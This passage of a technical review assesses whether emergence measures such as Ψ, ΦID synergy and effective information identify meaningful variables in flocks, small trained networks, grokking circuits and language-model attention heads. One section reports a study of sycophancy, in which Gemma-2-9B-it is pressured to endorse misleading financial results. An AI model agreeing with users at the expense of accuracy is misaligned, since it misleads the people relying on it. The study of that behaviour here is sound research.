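| Birds, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Sas and colleagues expected the moderate setting, which looks most like a real flock, to score highest. It does with Ψ and with the first correction, but with the full correction the rigid flock scores higher. The uncorrected value for the rigid flock varies widely, with a standard deviation of 1.65 across runs. The expected ranking is based on how the flocks look, a looser standard than the gas law or the logic diagrams. Sas and colleagues want more settings tested before drawing a strict conclusion.

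There is also no faulty macrovariable for comparison, and Ψ can be positive even when particles never interact. For example, ten particles could follow independent random paths, each with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next. If all the variables are Gaussian, the particles' average carries 1.20 bits about its own next value, while their separate contributions add up to 0.61 bits. Ψ is therefore 0.59 bits, nearly as high as for the moderate flock. This counts as emergence under the theory because no single particle predicts the average as well as the average itself does. The average would also qualify as a causal abstraction, since its next value depends only on its current value and new noise. But neither result would show that the particles form a flock.

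## Experiments on small trained networks

In the systems of the last section, researchers wrote down the right description first and then tested measures against it. Small trained networks are a more relevant test because training determines how they represent their task, though researchers can still choose a task whose structure they know. Several studies have tracked an emergence measure while such a network learns, and most found that it changes at around the time performance improves. This timing doesn't establish that the high-scoring variable is one an interpretability researcher would also find, and few of these studies examined what their variables represent.

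### Predicting a hidden system through a bottleneck

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next step of a time series. They generated each series from a three-variable system, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos, then rotated the variables at random into ten dimensions and added noise. The natural high-level description of the data is the three original variables, which the network never receives directly.

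Most of the network is a "reservoir", a recurrent network of 500 units whose random connections never change. If *X* is the input and *Y* the state of the reservoir,

$$Y_t=(1-h)\,Y_{t-1}+h\tanh(A\,Y_{t-1}+U\,X_t+b),\qquad Z_t=C\,Y_t$$

where *A*, *U* and *b* are fixed and *h* sets how quickly the units forget. Training adjusts *C*, which compresses the 500 units into a narrow bottleneck layer *Z*, and a linear regression predicts the next input from *Z*. The micro-units are the 500 reservoir units. The macrovariable *V* is the projection of the bottleneck onto the three directions in which it varies most. The measure is Ψ, the information that *V* carries about its own next value minus the sum of what the single units carry about it.

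With the bottleneck, the network could predict new rotations of its three training systems and three systems absent from training. Without it, the network fitted the training data but failed on both. Over 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its highest value. Rajpal and Goodman call the early part memorisation and the later part generalisation, and link the turn in Ψ to grokking. Final Ψ was higher on harder versions of the task, where the series loses memory of its past after fewer samples.

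They also related the two parts of Ψ to prediction error across trained networks. Networks whose *V* predicted itself better had lower error. Among networks with equal self-prediction, error was lower where single units predicted *V* less well. The networks with the lowest error therefore had a predictable macrovariable spread thinly over many units, a combination that gives a high Ψ.

To check what *V* represents, Rajpal and Goodman used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The similarity between *V* and the three true variables grew with the width of the bottleneck and peaked at ten units, the width of the input, where prediction error was also lowest. This is one of the few direct checks of content in this literature, but it is an easy one to pass. Each input is already a rotated copy of the true variables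 plus noise, so an ordinary principal component analysis of the input would also recover them, up to a linear change. The difficult part of the task is finding a code that works for every rotation, which the similarity score does not measure. The score also doesn't show that any single bottleneck unit represents one of the variables.

The same paper reports a similar dip and rise in Ψ for bottlenecks trained on recordings from eight rats learning a maze. The comparison with grokking is weaker here because it is based mainly on the shape of the Ψ curve.

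### What the controls show

*Invariance before structure* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, repeats the experiment with much better controls. They trained 20 ensembles of networks, each with 100 settings of the reservoir's hyperparameters (such as how strongly the units drive one another) and four starting points for the bottleneck. Error fell steadily on the training systems, on new rotations and on unseen systems. The networks therefore did not go through the period that defines grokking, when a network has fitted its training data but still fails on new data.

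Ψ again dipped, reaching its minimum by about epoch 10, and was halfway through its later rise by about epoch 40. In control runs, the networks had to predict a target that was either shuffled in time or taken from another sequence. Ψ dipped there too, but it did not recover. The dip therefore cannot be a sign of memorising the task, as the earlier paper suggested it was, while the rise does depend on learning how the system changes over time. The controls also provide macrovariables that score low, as they should, which earlier tests of Ψ on flocks lacked.

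Networks trained on the real target gained about 115 nats (166 bits) more Ψ than their controls. *V* has only three dimensions, and its unexplained variance would have to shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ for it to predict itself 115 nats better. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the other part of Ψ, the information in the 500 single units, which fell by an average of 0.23 nats per unit. The reservoir never changes, so the units' activity on a given input stays the same throughout training, but the combination of units that the bottleneck reads out changes.

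Ψ was negative throughout, as is usual in large systems where many units carry the same information, even though Rajpal and Goodman corrected for redundancy between pairs of units. They therefore interpret only relative changes in Ψ, which is risky when every value is negative. A macrovariable that nothing can predict, including its own past, has a Ψ of exactly 0, which is higher than the value for any network in the study. If *V* became noisier, the small self-prediction term would fall a little and the sum over 500 units could fall a lot, in which case Ψ would rise. That probably didn't happen here, since the prediction error fell and *V* came to carry more information about the true variables. Still, a rising Ψ needs support from a second measurement.

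The follow-up also introduces a measure of whether different reservoirs lead to the same representation:

$$\Lambda=1-\frac{I(\theta;F(V))}{I(\theta;F(X))}$$

Here *X* is the reservoir's activity, θ is the hyperparameter setting, and *F* is a summary of either the representation or the activity. Both information terms are calculated with the input sequence and the bottleneck's starting point held fixed. If the activity carries 2 bits of information about a network's setting and the representation carries 0.08, Λ is 0.96. On the training systems, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96. It was halfway through this rise by about epoch 8, about 32 epochs before Ψ was halfway through its own. In the shuffled controls, Λ reached only about 0.85.

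For the representation, *F* is a single number, the amount of information that *V* carries about the true variables. Λ therefore cannot distinguish two networks that capture different aspects of the system equally well. A value of Λ near 1 means that the networks encode similar amounts of information, but they may not encode the same information.

### Reinforcement learning agents, and an earlier study of effective information

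In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. They trained agents in six environments, from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used two network types (feed-forward and recurrent) and two learning algorithms per environment, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. The micro-units were the 64 units of the layer from which the agent chooses its action. The measure, taken from integrated information decomposition (ΦID), was the sum of the information that the whole carries about the future of its parts and the information it carries about its own future.

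Computing ΦID on 64 units is intractable, so Pigozzi and Levin split the units into two weakly connected groups, averaged the activity within each, and applied ΦID to the two averages. Averaging removes most of what an interpretability researcher would look for, because a feature that only a few units represent, or that raises some units as much as it lowers others, nearly disappears.

They described each run's emergence curve with a handful of statistics, such as its trend and number of peaks, and scored from −1 to 1 whether these moved over time in the direction associated with higher reward. The scores were 0.99 for the pendulum, 1.00 for a lunar lander, 0.86, 0.35 and 0.49 for three walking robots, and −0.95 for Crafter. Scores for standard statistics of the same layer, such as entropy and activation size, did not differ significantly from these. From one step to the next, the emergence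 curve had almost no relation to the reward.

Pigozzi and Levin also trained a model to predict an agent's final reward from the first fifth of its training. Causal emergence predicted final reward better than the best single standard statistic in all six environments. The standard statistics combined did better than causal emergence in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the full set improved the prediction in three environments, so at least in those three it carries some information about learning that the simpler statistics lack.

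Pigozzi and Levin did not examine what the 64 units or their two averages represent. They say that their results cannot establish whether causal emergence drives learning. The hypothesis in their title is about timing and direction, and it could be true of agents whose internal variables nobody can interpret.

Researchers have tracked emergence measures through training since at least 2020, when Marrow, Michaud and Hoel published *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*. They adapted effective information (EI) to feed-forward networks by perturbing units and measuring how much information flows onward. On two small classification tasks, Iris (flower measurements) and MNIST (handwritten digits), EI changed mainly when learning occurred, at the steps in the loss curve. They also placed each network on a "causal plane" whose axes are sensitivity and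 degeneracy, and followed its path during training. A network's position on this plane describes its connections as a whole and does not identify a macrovariable that could be compared with a feature.

### The circuit behind grokking

Modular addition is a better test of content because researchers have worked out the circuit by hand. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the remaining pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to almost 100%.

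The network turns addition into rotation. It represents each input *a* and *b* by the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to it, then uses trigonometric identities to obtain the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*. The score for each possible answer *c* is a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)=\cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\cos(w_kc)+\sin\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\sin(w_kc),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

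Each term is largest when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because its term is always 0.998 for some wrong answer and 1 for the right one. The network uses five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves peak together only at the right answer.

Several tests support this account, and together they are unusually strong evidence for a high-level description of a trained network. The matrix that maps neurons to answers has almost exactly ten meaningful directions, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple function of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activity, the loss halved. When they removed those directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

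It also let them watch the circuit form. Their "restricted loss" is the loss when the network's output keeps only the five frequencies, and their "excluded loss" is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised the training data. From 1,400 to 9,400 the circuit formed, and performance on the training data gradually came to depend on the five frequencies, while the loss on new pairs stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000 weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution. The network suddenly generalised only in this last phase, after the circuit had formed.

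### The synergy curve beside the circuit

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for the same kind of hidden progress without working out a circuit. They trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons to add modulo 97. They grouped the neurons into 10 clusters of similar activity and computed the O-information of every combination of clusters. O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. At each point in training, they used the most negative value as the measure of synergy and the most positive as the measure of redundancy.

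The result depended on weight decay. At a high setting (2.0), synergy rose to a peak, then fell as redundancy and test accuracy rose. At a low setting (0.1), synergy rose, fell, rose again and then fell. The table aligns the phases by order because epochs are not comparable between the two groups, which used different architectures, moduli and learning rates.

| Stage | Circuit (Nanda and colleagues) | Synergy, weight decay 2.0 | Synergy, weight decay 0.1 |
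|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Memorisation, epochs 0–1,400 | Low, with high redundancy | Low, with high redundancy |
| Middle | Circuit forms, epochs 1,400–9,400 | Rises to a peak | Rises, falls, rises again |
| Generalisation | Cleanup, epochs 9,400–14,000 | Falls while redundancy rises | Falls while redundancy rises |

The order of events matches fairly well at high weight decay. In both measurements, the main internal change comes before the jump in accuracy, and some simplification occurs during the jump. The match is worse at low weight decay, because nothing in the transformer's smooth progress corresponds to the temporary collapse of synergy.

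This order conflicts with part of the conjecture by Riedl and Rosas that synergy takes over from redundancy at the jump in generalisation. They argue that redundant and unique information give a network an immediate direction in which to improve, while a synergistic target gives no single weight a useful gradient signal until several happen to be coordinated. They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support, and the early rise in synergy in that experiment does support them, but synergy was falling at the jump itself. A version of the conjecture in which synergy peaks first and then gives way to a more redundant solution would fit the data better. Riedl and Rosas also predict that regularisers that suppress higher-order dependencies should delay generalisation and leave memorisation intact, which can be tested without relying on the exact timing.

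Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts whether a network will grok. They compared two weight decays at which the network grokked (0.1 and 2.0) with two at which it did not (10 and 50), and found lower synergy at the two higher values. Weight decay that strong could lower synergy simply by preventing the network from learning much of anything. Clauw and colleagues say the claim needs more models and statistical tests.

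In modular addition, if *a* and *b* are random, neither alone gives any information about their sum modulo 113, but together they give all 6.82 bits. The task is therefore pure synergy between its inputs, like XOR. The same is true of a lookup table that memorises every pair, so a decomposition with the inputs as its sources would not distinguish memorising from generalising. Clauw and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring interactions among neurons.

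### Do the synergistic neurons form the circuit?

Clauw and colleagues tested whether the most synergistic neurons matter. They extracted the subnetwork with the highest synergy while synergy was rising, set all other neurons to zero, and trained it alone. With high weight decay, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With low weight decay, it did about as well as the full network, and its test accuracy rose less suddenly. They ran the same test on the remaining neurons, which they call the inverse subnetwork, and concede that the difference was "not that large" in the models with a clear synergy peak. If most subsets of a network can learn the task, the success of one subset is weak evidence that synergy picks out the neurons that matter.

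They did not compare the synergistic neurons with Fourier features, though this would be feasible because networks of this type also learn such features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how Fourier features arise from random starting weights in a two-layer fully connected network, and uses them to explain the timeline from memorisation to delayed generalisation. Computing the O-information at the checkpoints of such a run would let researchers plot it alongside the development of the Fourier features over the same training steps.

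However, the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found may not be the right one to look for in Clauw and colleagues' networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier results in which fully connected networks with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. For a modulus of 97, that would be 48 frequencies, which ten clusters of neurons cannot represent separately, so each cluster would probably mix several. The paper also cites work showing that changing hyperparameters can change the algorithm a network learns, so Clauw and colleagues' networks might not even share a circuit across weight decays.

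A small calculation shows a further obstacle to reading content from O-information. Suppose that three neurons respond to the same rotating angle θ, each with its own preferred angle φ:

$$x_i=\cos(\theta-\varphi_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

The noise has variance 0.01, and θ is uniformly distributed. When the three preferred angles are 120 degrees apart, a Gaussian estimate of the O-information is about −1.7 bits. This is strong synergy, because any two neurons together predict the third much better than either does alone. When all three neurons prefer the same angle, the estimate is about +2.1 bits, which is strong redundancy. An interpretability researcher would say that both groups track the same frequency. A shift from redundancy to synergy in a Fourier circuit could therefore come from neurons spreading out their preferred angles or from a new algorithm forming.

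### Networks trained to find macrovariables

The studies so far score variables that were identified by other means. Another approach is to train a network to find a high-scoring macrovariable, and one then has to ask what that variable represents.

The Neural Information Squeezer of Zhang and Liu, which recovered the position and velocity of a weight on a spring, compresses a system's state in two steps. An invertible neural network first rewrites the *p* numbers of the state as *p* other numbers, with no loss of information. The method then keeps *q* of them as the macrovariable and discards the rest. To return to the micro level, it replaces the discarded numbers with random Gaussian ones and runs the network backward. The method therefore works well only if the discarded numbers can be replaced by noise.

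Without this return step, a search for high EI could map every state to the same constant. The macro dynamics would then leave every value unchanged. EI is computed by intervening uniformly over a range of values, including values the variable never takes, so these dynamics would look perfectly deterministic and score highly. Zhang and Liu exclude this solution by requiring the macrovariable to reconstruct the micro state to within a small error. They therefore judge a macrovariable partly by reconstruction, which is also one of the criteria for training a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

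*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* presents the successor method, NIS+, which also trains for high EI. The clearest test of what it learns uses the SIR model of an epidemic, which follows the shares of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered. Given only noisy micro-level data generated from this model, NIS+ learned macro dynamics close to the true ones. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, it matched the true dynamics better than the original Squeezer did. When the noise was too strong, NIS+ could no longer identify the macro dynamics accurately.

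The variables here have a readable meaning because the researchers planted it. The data are simulated measurements of an epidemic, so the result is about how well the method recovers the variables of a system outside the network. Using the method for interpretability would require a trained network's activations as the micro data, and there would be no planted answer to confirm the result. Zhang and Liu draw a related distinction between causal representation learning, which tries to extract hidden causal variables from data, and their method, which tries to find a good coarse-graining of known micro dynamics.

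Another group uses Ψ as the training objective. *Learning Causally Emergent Representations* (Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas, 2023) presented a proof of concept that uses differentiable estimates of mutual information to train a network to find a function of a system's parts with high Ψ. *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further. On synthetic data with a known answer, both versions detected the emergent variables and recovered the true amount of emergence. Recovering the right amount is good evidence that the estimator works, but weaker evidence that the learned variable would be interpretable on real data, where the emergent variables aren't known in advance.

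### Scores that leave the variable undetermined

The table sets out how far each study went in checking the meaning of its variables.

| Study | Micro-units | Measure | Check of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajpal and Goodman, both papers | 500 reservoir units | Ψ | Similarity to the three true variables |
| Pigozzi and Levin | 64 units, averaged into two groups | ΦID | None |
| Clauw and colleagues | 250 neurons in 10 clusters | O-information | None, only the accuracy of subnetworks |
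| Zhang and Liu | Variables of simulated systems | EI per dimension | Match with planted variables |
| *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* | Variables of simulated systems, brain scans | EI | Match with planted dynamics (epidemic) |
| McSharry and colleagues | Parts of a synthetic system | Ψ | Match with planted amount of emergence |

The variables that were checked generally passed. But in the reservoir experiment, *V* was learned by training on prediction and only scored with Ψ afterwards, so its resemblance to the true variables comes from the prediction task. In the epidemic experiment, the emergence score helped produce the variable, so NIS+ is the best evidence here that maximising an emergence measure can lead to a meaningful result.

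A high Ψ does not determine a unique variable, because mutual information stays the same when a variable is relabelled in any reversible way. If *V* consists of three numbers, rotating them or replacing each with its cube leaves Ψ unchanged. Position, speed and direction could therefore score the same as an unreadable mixture of all three. The true variables and the mixture would also get the same value of *I(V;L)*, the measure of alignment in *Invariance before structure*, where *L* stands for the true variables.

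Unlike Ψ, a sparse autoencoder's objective depends on the choice of directions, because rotating a sparse code usually makes it less sparse. Maximising Ψ could therefore find the right subspace, for example the ten directions of the modular addition circuit, and still leave the five frequencies mixed together inside it. EI is less ambiguous, because cubing a uniformly distributed variable makes its distribution non-uniform. However, the variable with the highest EI depends on the range and scale of the interventions, and the scale with the highest EI isn't guaranteed to be the one a person would find readable.

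## Measurements and ablations in language models

The main evidence for large language models comes from Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who ranked the attention heads of several open models by synergy. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and damaging them reduced the models' performance more than damaging other heads did. The study did not test whether these heads belong to any known circuit. Later in 2026, a study of sycophancy measured synergy by removing heads in pairs instead. That same year, a team at Anthropic described another structure in much the same layers as the synergistic heads.

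### From head outputs to a ranking

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took their method from an earlier study of the human brain, which found a "synergistic core" in regions associated with complex cognition. Their micro-units are attention heads, except in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, where they are experts. This kind of model splits part of each layer into many smaller networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

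Each model answered 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. Some asked for corrections to sentences such as "He go to school every day", and others for the answer to a word problem or a poem about a journey through a desert. For each of the 100 tokens *t* that the model generated, the activation of head *i* was

$$a_i(t)=\Big\lVert \sum_{s\le t} w_{i,t,s}\,v_{i,s}\Big\rVert_2$$

Here *v* is the value vector that the head reads from the current or an earlier token *s*, and *w* is the weight it gives that token. The head sets the weights by comparing the current token with all the tokens so far, and they sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, and its activation is the L2 norm (length) of that output. Each head therefore has a series of 100 activations for each prompt.

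For every pair of heads, integrated information decomposition (ΦID) then splits into 16 terms the information that the two lengths at one token carry about the two lengths at the next. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues kept two of these terms, persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) and persistent redundancy (Red→Red). Persistent redundancy is information that each head holds at both tokens. They ranked the heads by comparing each head's averages of the two terms over prompts and pairs.

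Averaging over pairs favours heads that are mildly synergistic with many others. In a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 small, each head is in 143 pairs. A head that has 1 bit of synergy with one other head and none with the rest would average only 0.007 bits. Circuits often consist of such specific pairings.

### The synergistic middle

In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the average rank per layer follows an inverted U. The middle layers are mostly synergistic, and the early and late layers are mostly redundant. Pythia-1B did not show this shape at the start of training, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce it.

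Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the pairwise synergy and redundancy values as the connections of two networks of heads. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning short paths link most pairs of heads. The redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning it divides more cleanly into clusters. The brain study had found the same contrast.

These results depend on what the measure counts as synergy. The minimum mutual information (MMI) rule can give a positive synergy value for unrelated parts, and the problem gets worse when ΦID applies the rule to both the present and the future. Suppose each of two heads produces either a long or a short output, with equal probability.

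| Behaviour of the two heads | Persistent synergy (bits) | Persistent redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, and each keeps its length from token to token | 2 | 0 |
| Always the same length, which they keep from token to token | 0 | 1 |
| Each changes at random, but whether the two lengths match stays fixed | 1 | 0 |

Only the third pair has any real synergy, yet the unrelated pair scores twice as high. The rule counts 1 bit as redundant for the unrelated pair, although its heads share no information. Four of the other terms then have to be −1, and persistent synergy has to be 2 for the total to be correct. The redundancy formula printed in the paper takes the minimum separately for each value of the target, but gives the same results for these three pairs.

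A head whose activity is steady and unrelated to that of other heads would therefore rank as highly synergistic. This is an inference from the formula, and how much of the measured synergy arises this way is unknown. It would fit the other findings. Training could well produce specialised heads with steady activity, which would explain the pattern in Pythia-1B. Heads that respond to the same signal would form clusters in the redundancy network, while unrelated heads throughout the model would be linked in the synergy network. One check would be to measure the synergy between one head's series from one prompt and another head's series from a different prompt, since that synergy can't come from an interaction.

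### Removing and disturbing the heads

The ranking itself only describes ordinary activity, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened. In the first experiment they switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the original model and the ablated one,

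$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{x} p_{\text{original}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)}{p_{\text{ablated}}(x)}$$

averaged over the generated tokens. If the original model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the ablated model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Both models read the text that the original one had written, so an early difference could not lead the ablated model into a different answer and inflate the later values.

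In all four models, removing heads or experts in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them in random order, which was repeated five times. No run started with the most redundant heads. KL divergence also measures how much the predictions change, not whether they get better or worse.

The second experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, after adding Gaussian noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads. The noise went into the weights that form each head's query and those that write its output. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, it went into all the parameters of the chosen experts. Accuracy fell most with noise in synergistic heads, less with noise in random ones, and least with noise in redundant ones.

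Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the last result to the robustness that comes from redundancy. That explanation works if the intervention leaves some copies of the information intact. But they added noise to a whole group of the most redundant heads at once. This group probably included many heads that carry the same signal, which would leave fewer copies to compensate. The small drop may simply mean that those heads matter little for MATH.

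### Training only the synergistic heads

The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half, or a random half. With reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems, updating the synergistic half gave the best accuracy. Its advantage in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half.

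A *g* of 5.0 is very large, but *g* measures the difference relative to the variation between runs, not how many more problems the model solved. Each condition had only five runs, so an approximate 95% interval for the *g* of 1.4 is about 0 to 2.8, and the advantage over random heads is much less certain than the advantage over redundant ones. Each run's score was also the best of six checkpoints, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

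With supervised fine-tuning on solved mathematics problems, the three halves did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that supervised training tends to produce memorisation and reinforcement learning tends to produce generalisation. They argue that a model could store memorised facts anywhere, while generalising would depend on the heads that integrate information. This is plausible, but the two kinds of training also differed in their data, and the experiment covers only one model and one benchmark.

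### Depth as a rival explanation

All three experiments compare synergistic heads with random ones, but the two groups differ in depth as well as synergy. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, while random heads come from all layers. Suppose that damaging a head lowers accuracy by 2 points if it is in the middle half of the layers and by 1 point otherwise, regardless of its synergy. Damaging random heads would then lower accuracy by 1.5 points per head on average, compared with 2 for synergistic heads drawn entirely from the middle and 1 for redundant heads drawn from the two ends. The noise experiment found the same order, which depth alone produces in this example.

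A control matched by layer would settle this. If the top quarter of a model with 144 heads consisted of six heads in each of six layers, the control would damage the other six heads in each of those layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe random and redundant controls but none matched by layer, so it is unknown whether the extra damage would remain under such a control. They don't describe one for the training experiment either, which leaves the same uncertainty about its result.

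Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the middle layers are essential for harder tasks such as mathematics. They cite several studies in which removing or skipping middle layers does little harm, and one that finds early layers more important, but they argue that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. If the earlier findings held for MATH, depth would work against the synergistic heads, and their larger effect would be more impressive. But if Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues are right, damage to the middle layers should hurt MATH more whichever heads it hits, which makes the matched control more important.

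### What the norm leaves out

The norm discards the direction of a head's output, so it can miss a feature. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 3, in one direction when the answer is "Mary" and in another when it is "John". The output carries 1 bit about the answer. But the recorded activation is always 3, so it carries no information and cannot show synergy or redundancy with any other head.

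The norm depends on how the head spreads its attention. The weights sum to 1, so the output is long when the head attends to one token with a long value vector, and shorter when it averages vectors that point in different directions. With two value vectors of length 1 at right angles, the norm is 1 if all the attention goes to one of them and 0.71 if it is split evenly. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how concentrated attention is from token to token. The formula also uses the output's length before it is multiplied by the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and that matrix can stretch some directions more than others.

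Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future work use measures that account for the geometry of the output vectors. They also list as a limitation that their analysis excludes the multilayer perceptrons, the part of each layer that researchers believe stores much of a model's factual knowledge.

The choice of time step also matters. Each step is one generated token, so the ranking measures how the activity of heads at one token predicts the activity of other heads at the next. A circuit such as the one for "Mary" operates within a single forward pass, where heads in early layers pass information to heads in later layers. ΦID over tokens would detect those connections only if they also affected the lengths at the next token.

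### No comparison with known circuits

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not check whether their ranked heads include heads with known functions. They mention induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, but only as an example of what interpretability research has found. The published circuits described so far cannot be used for this check, because they come from GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-70M, and the ranking does not cover those models.

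Averaging over prompts would also limit a comparison. The 60 prompts cover varied tasks, and a head essential to one narrow behaviour could be inactive on most of them. Ranking heads by the same method, but only on prompts for one behaviour, would allow a fairer comparison with a circuit. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues similarly propose calculating synergy for individual tokens and prompts and using the result to guide the search for circuits.

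Their interventions provide some causal evidence, but only about large groups of heads. Disturbing a quarter of all heads can show that the group matters for mathematics, but not what individual heads do or how they work together, both of which a circuit analysis has to explain.

### Synergy measured by removing two heads

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager presenting misleading quarterly results as accurate and asking for a sign-off. The system prompt assigned the model a persona that was warm and harmony-seeking, approval-seeking, anxious to avoid conflict, or, as a baseline, neutral.

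They then removed attention heads one at a time, in pairs and in larger groups, and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. They measured the interaction between two heads by dividing the effect of removing both by the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They call a pair synergistic if this ratio is above 1 and redundant if it is below 1. The table shows four pairs under the warm persona, where L22H9 means head 9 in layer 22.

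| Heads | Sum of separate KL effects | KL effect of removing both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

This has a clear advantage over the ranking by ΦID because it intervenes on specific heads for a specific behaviour, which brings it much closer to circuit analysis. However, it measures a different quantity, and in simple examples the two labels are reversed.

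| What the two heads carry | Information-theoretic label | Lost without one head (bits) | Lost without both (bits) | Label from joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same one-bit answer | Redundant | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Two random bits whose XOR is the answer | Synergistic | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Two separate bits of a two-bit answer | Unique | 1 | 2 | Additive |

When two heads hold the same bit, either can replace the other, so performance drops only if both are removed. When the answer is the XOR of their bits, removing either head destroys it, and removing the other as well does no further damage. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small resemble the first case. They take over when the main name movers are removed, so removing both groups would presumably do more damage than the separate effects combined. The two groups would then count as synergistic in a joint-removal test, even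 though the backups provide redundancy.

This casts doubt on one interpretation in the sycophancy study. Jain and colleagues describe L22H10, L22H11 and L18H5 as backup heads that can substitute for one another, but substitutes should give a ratio above 1. The separate effects of L22H10 and L22H11 add up to 0.019, so at least one exceeds 0.009, yet removing both had an effect of only 0.004. Removing the second head apparently undid some of the damage from removing the first, which could happen if the two heads push the prediction in opposite directions.

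The ratios above 1 could also arise without any interaction between the heads. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's scores. If each of two heads independently shifts the same score by the same small amount, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, which gives a ratio of 2. The ratio for L22H9 and L22H3 is lower, at 1.74, so it is compatible with two heads that contribute separately in much the same direction. Jain and colleagues may be right that the heads cooperate, but the ratio alone doesn't establish it.

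The results differed again for larger groups of heads. Under the warm persona, removing Jain and colleagues' six priority heads together had 0.18 times the sum of their individual effects, while removing ten heads had 0.96 times the sum. Removing all ten had only 4.4% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is spread widely.

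Of the 96 heads examined, L30H7 was the most specific to sycophancy, with an effect 13 to 23 times that in the baseline. It did not stand out on any of the study's six attention statistics, which include the norm of the head's output. The attention pattern changed most in L26H12, yet removing that head barely affected the model's output. The L30H7 result shows that a head can matter a great deal without having an unusual output norm. It does not show that a synergy ranking would miss L30H7, because the study's norm statistic compares averages between personas, whereas ΦID uses variation from token to token.

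### A workspace in much the same layers

Interpretability researchers have found a second structure in the middle of language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience, where it means a limited store of information that many specialised brain processes can read. The brain study behind the synergistic core had linked the core it found to the same theory.

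Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer at the current and later tokens. For layer ℓ, they averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

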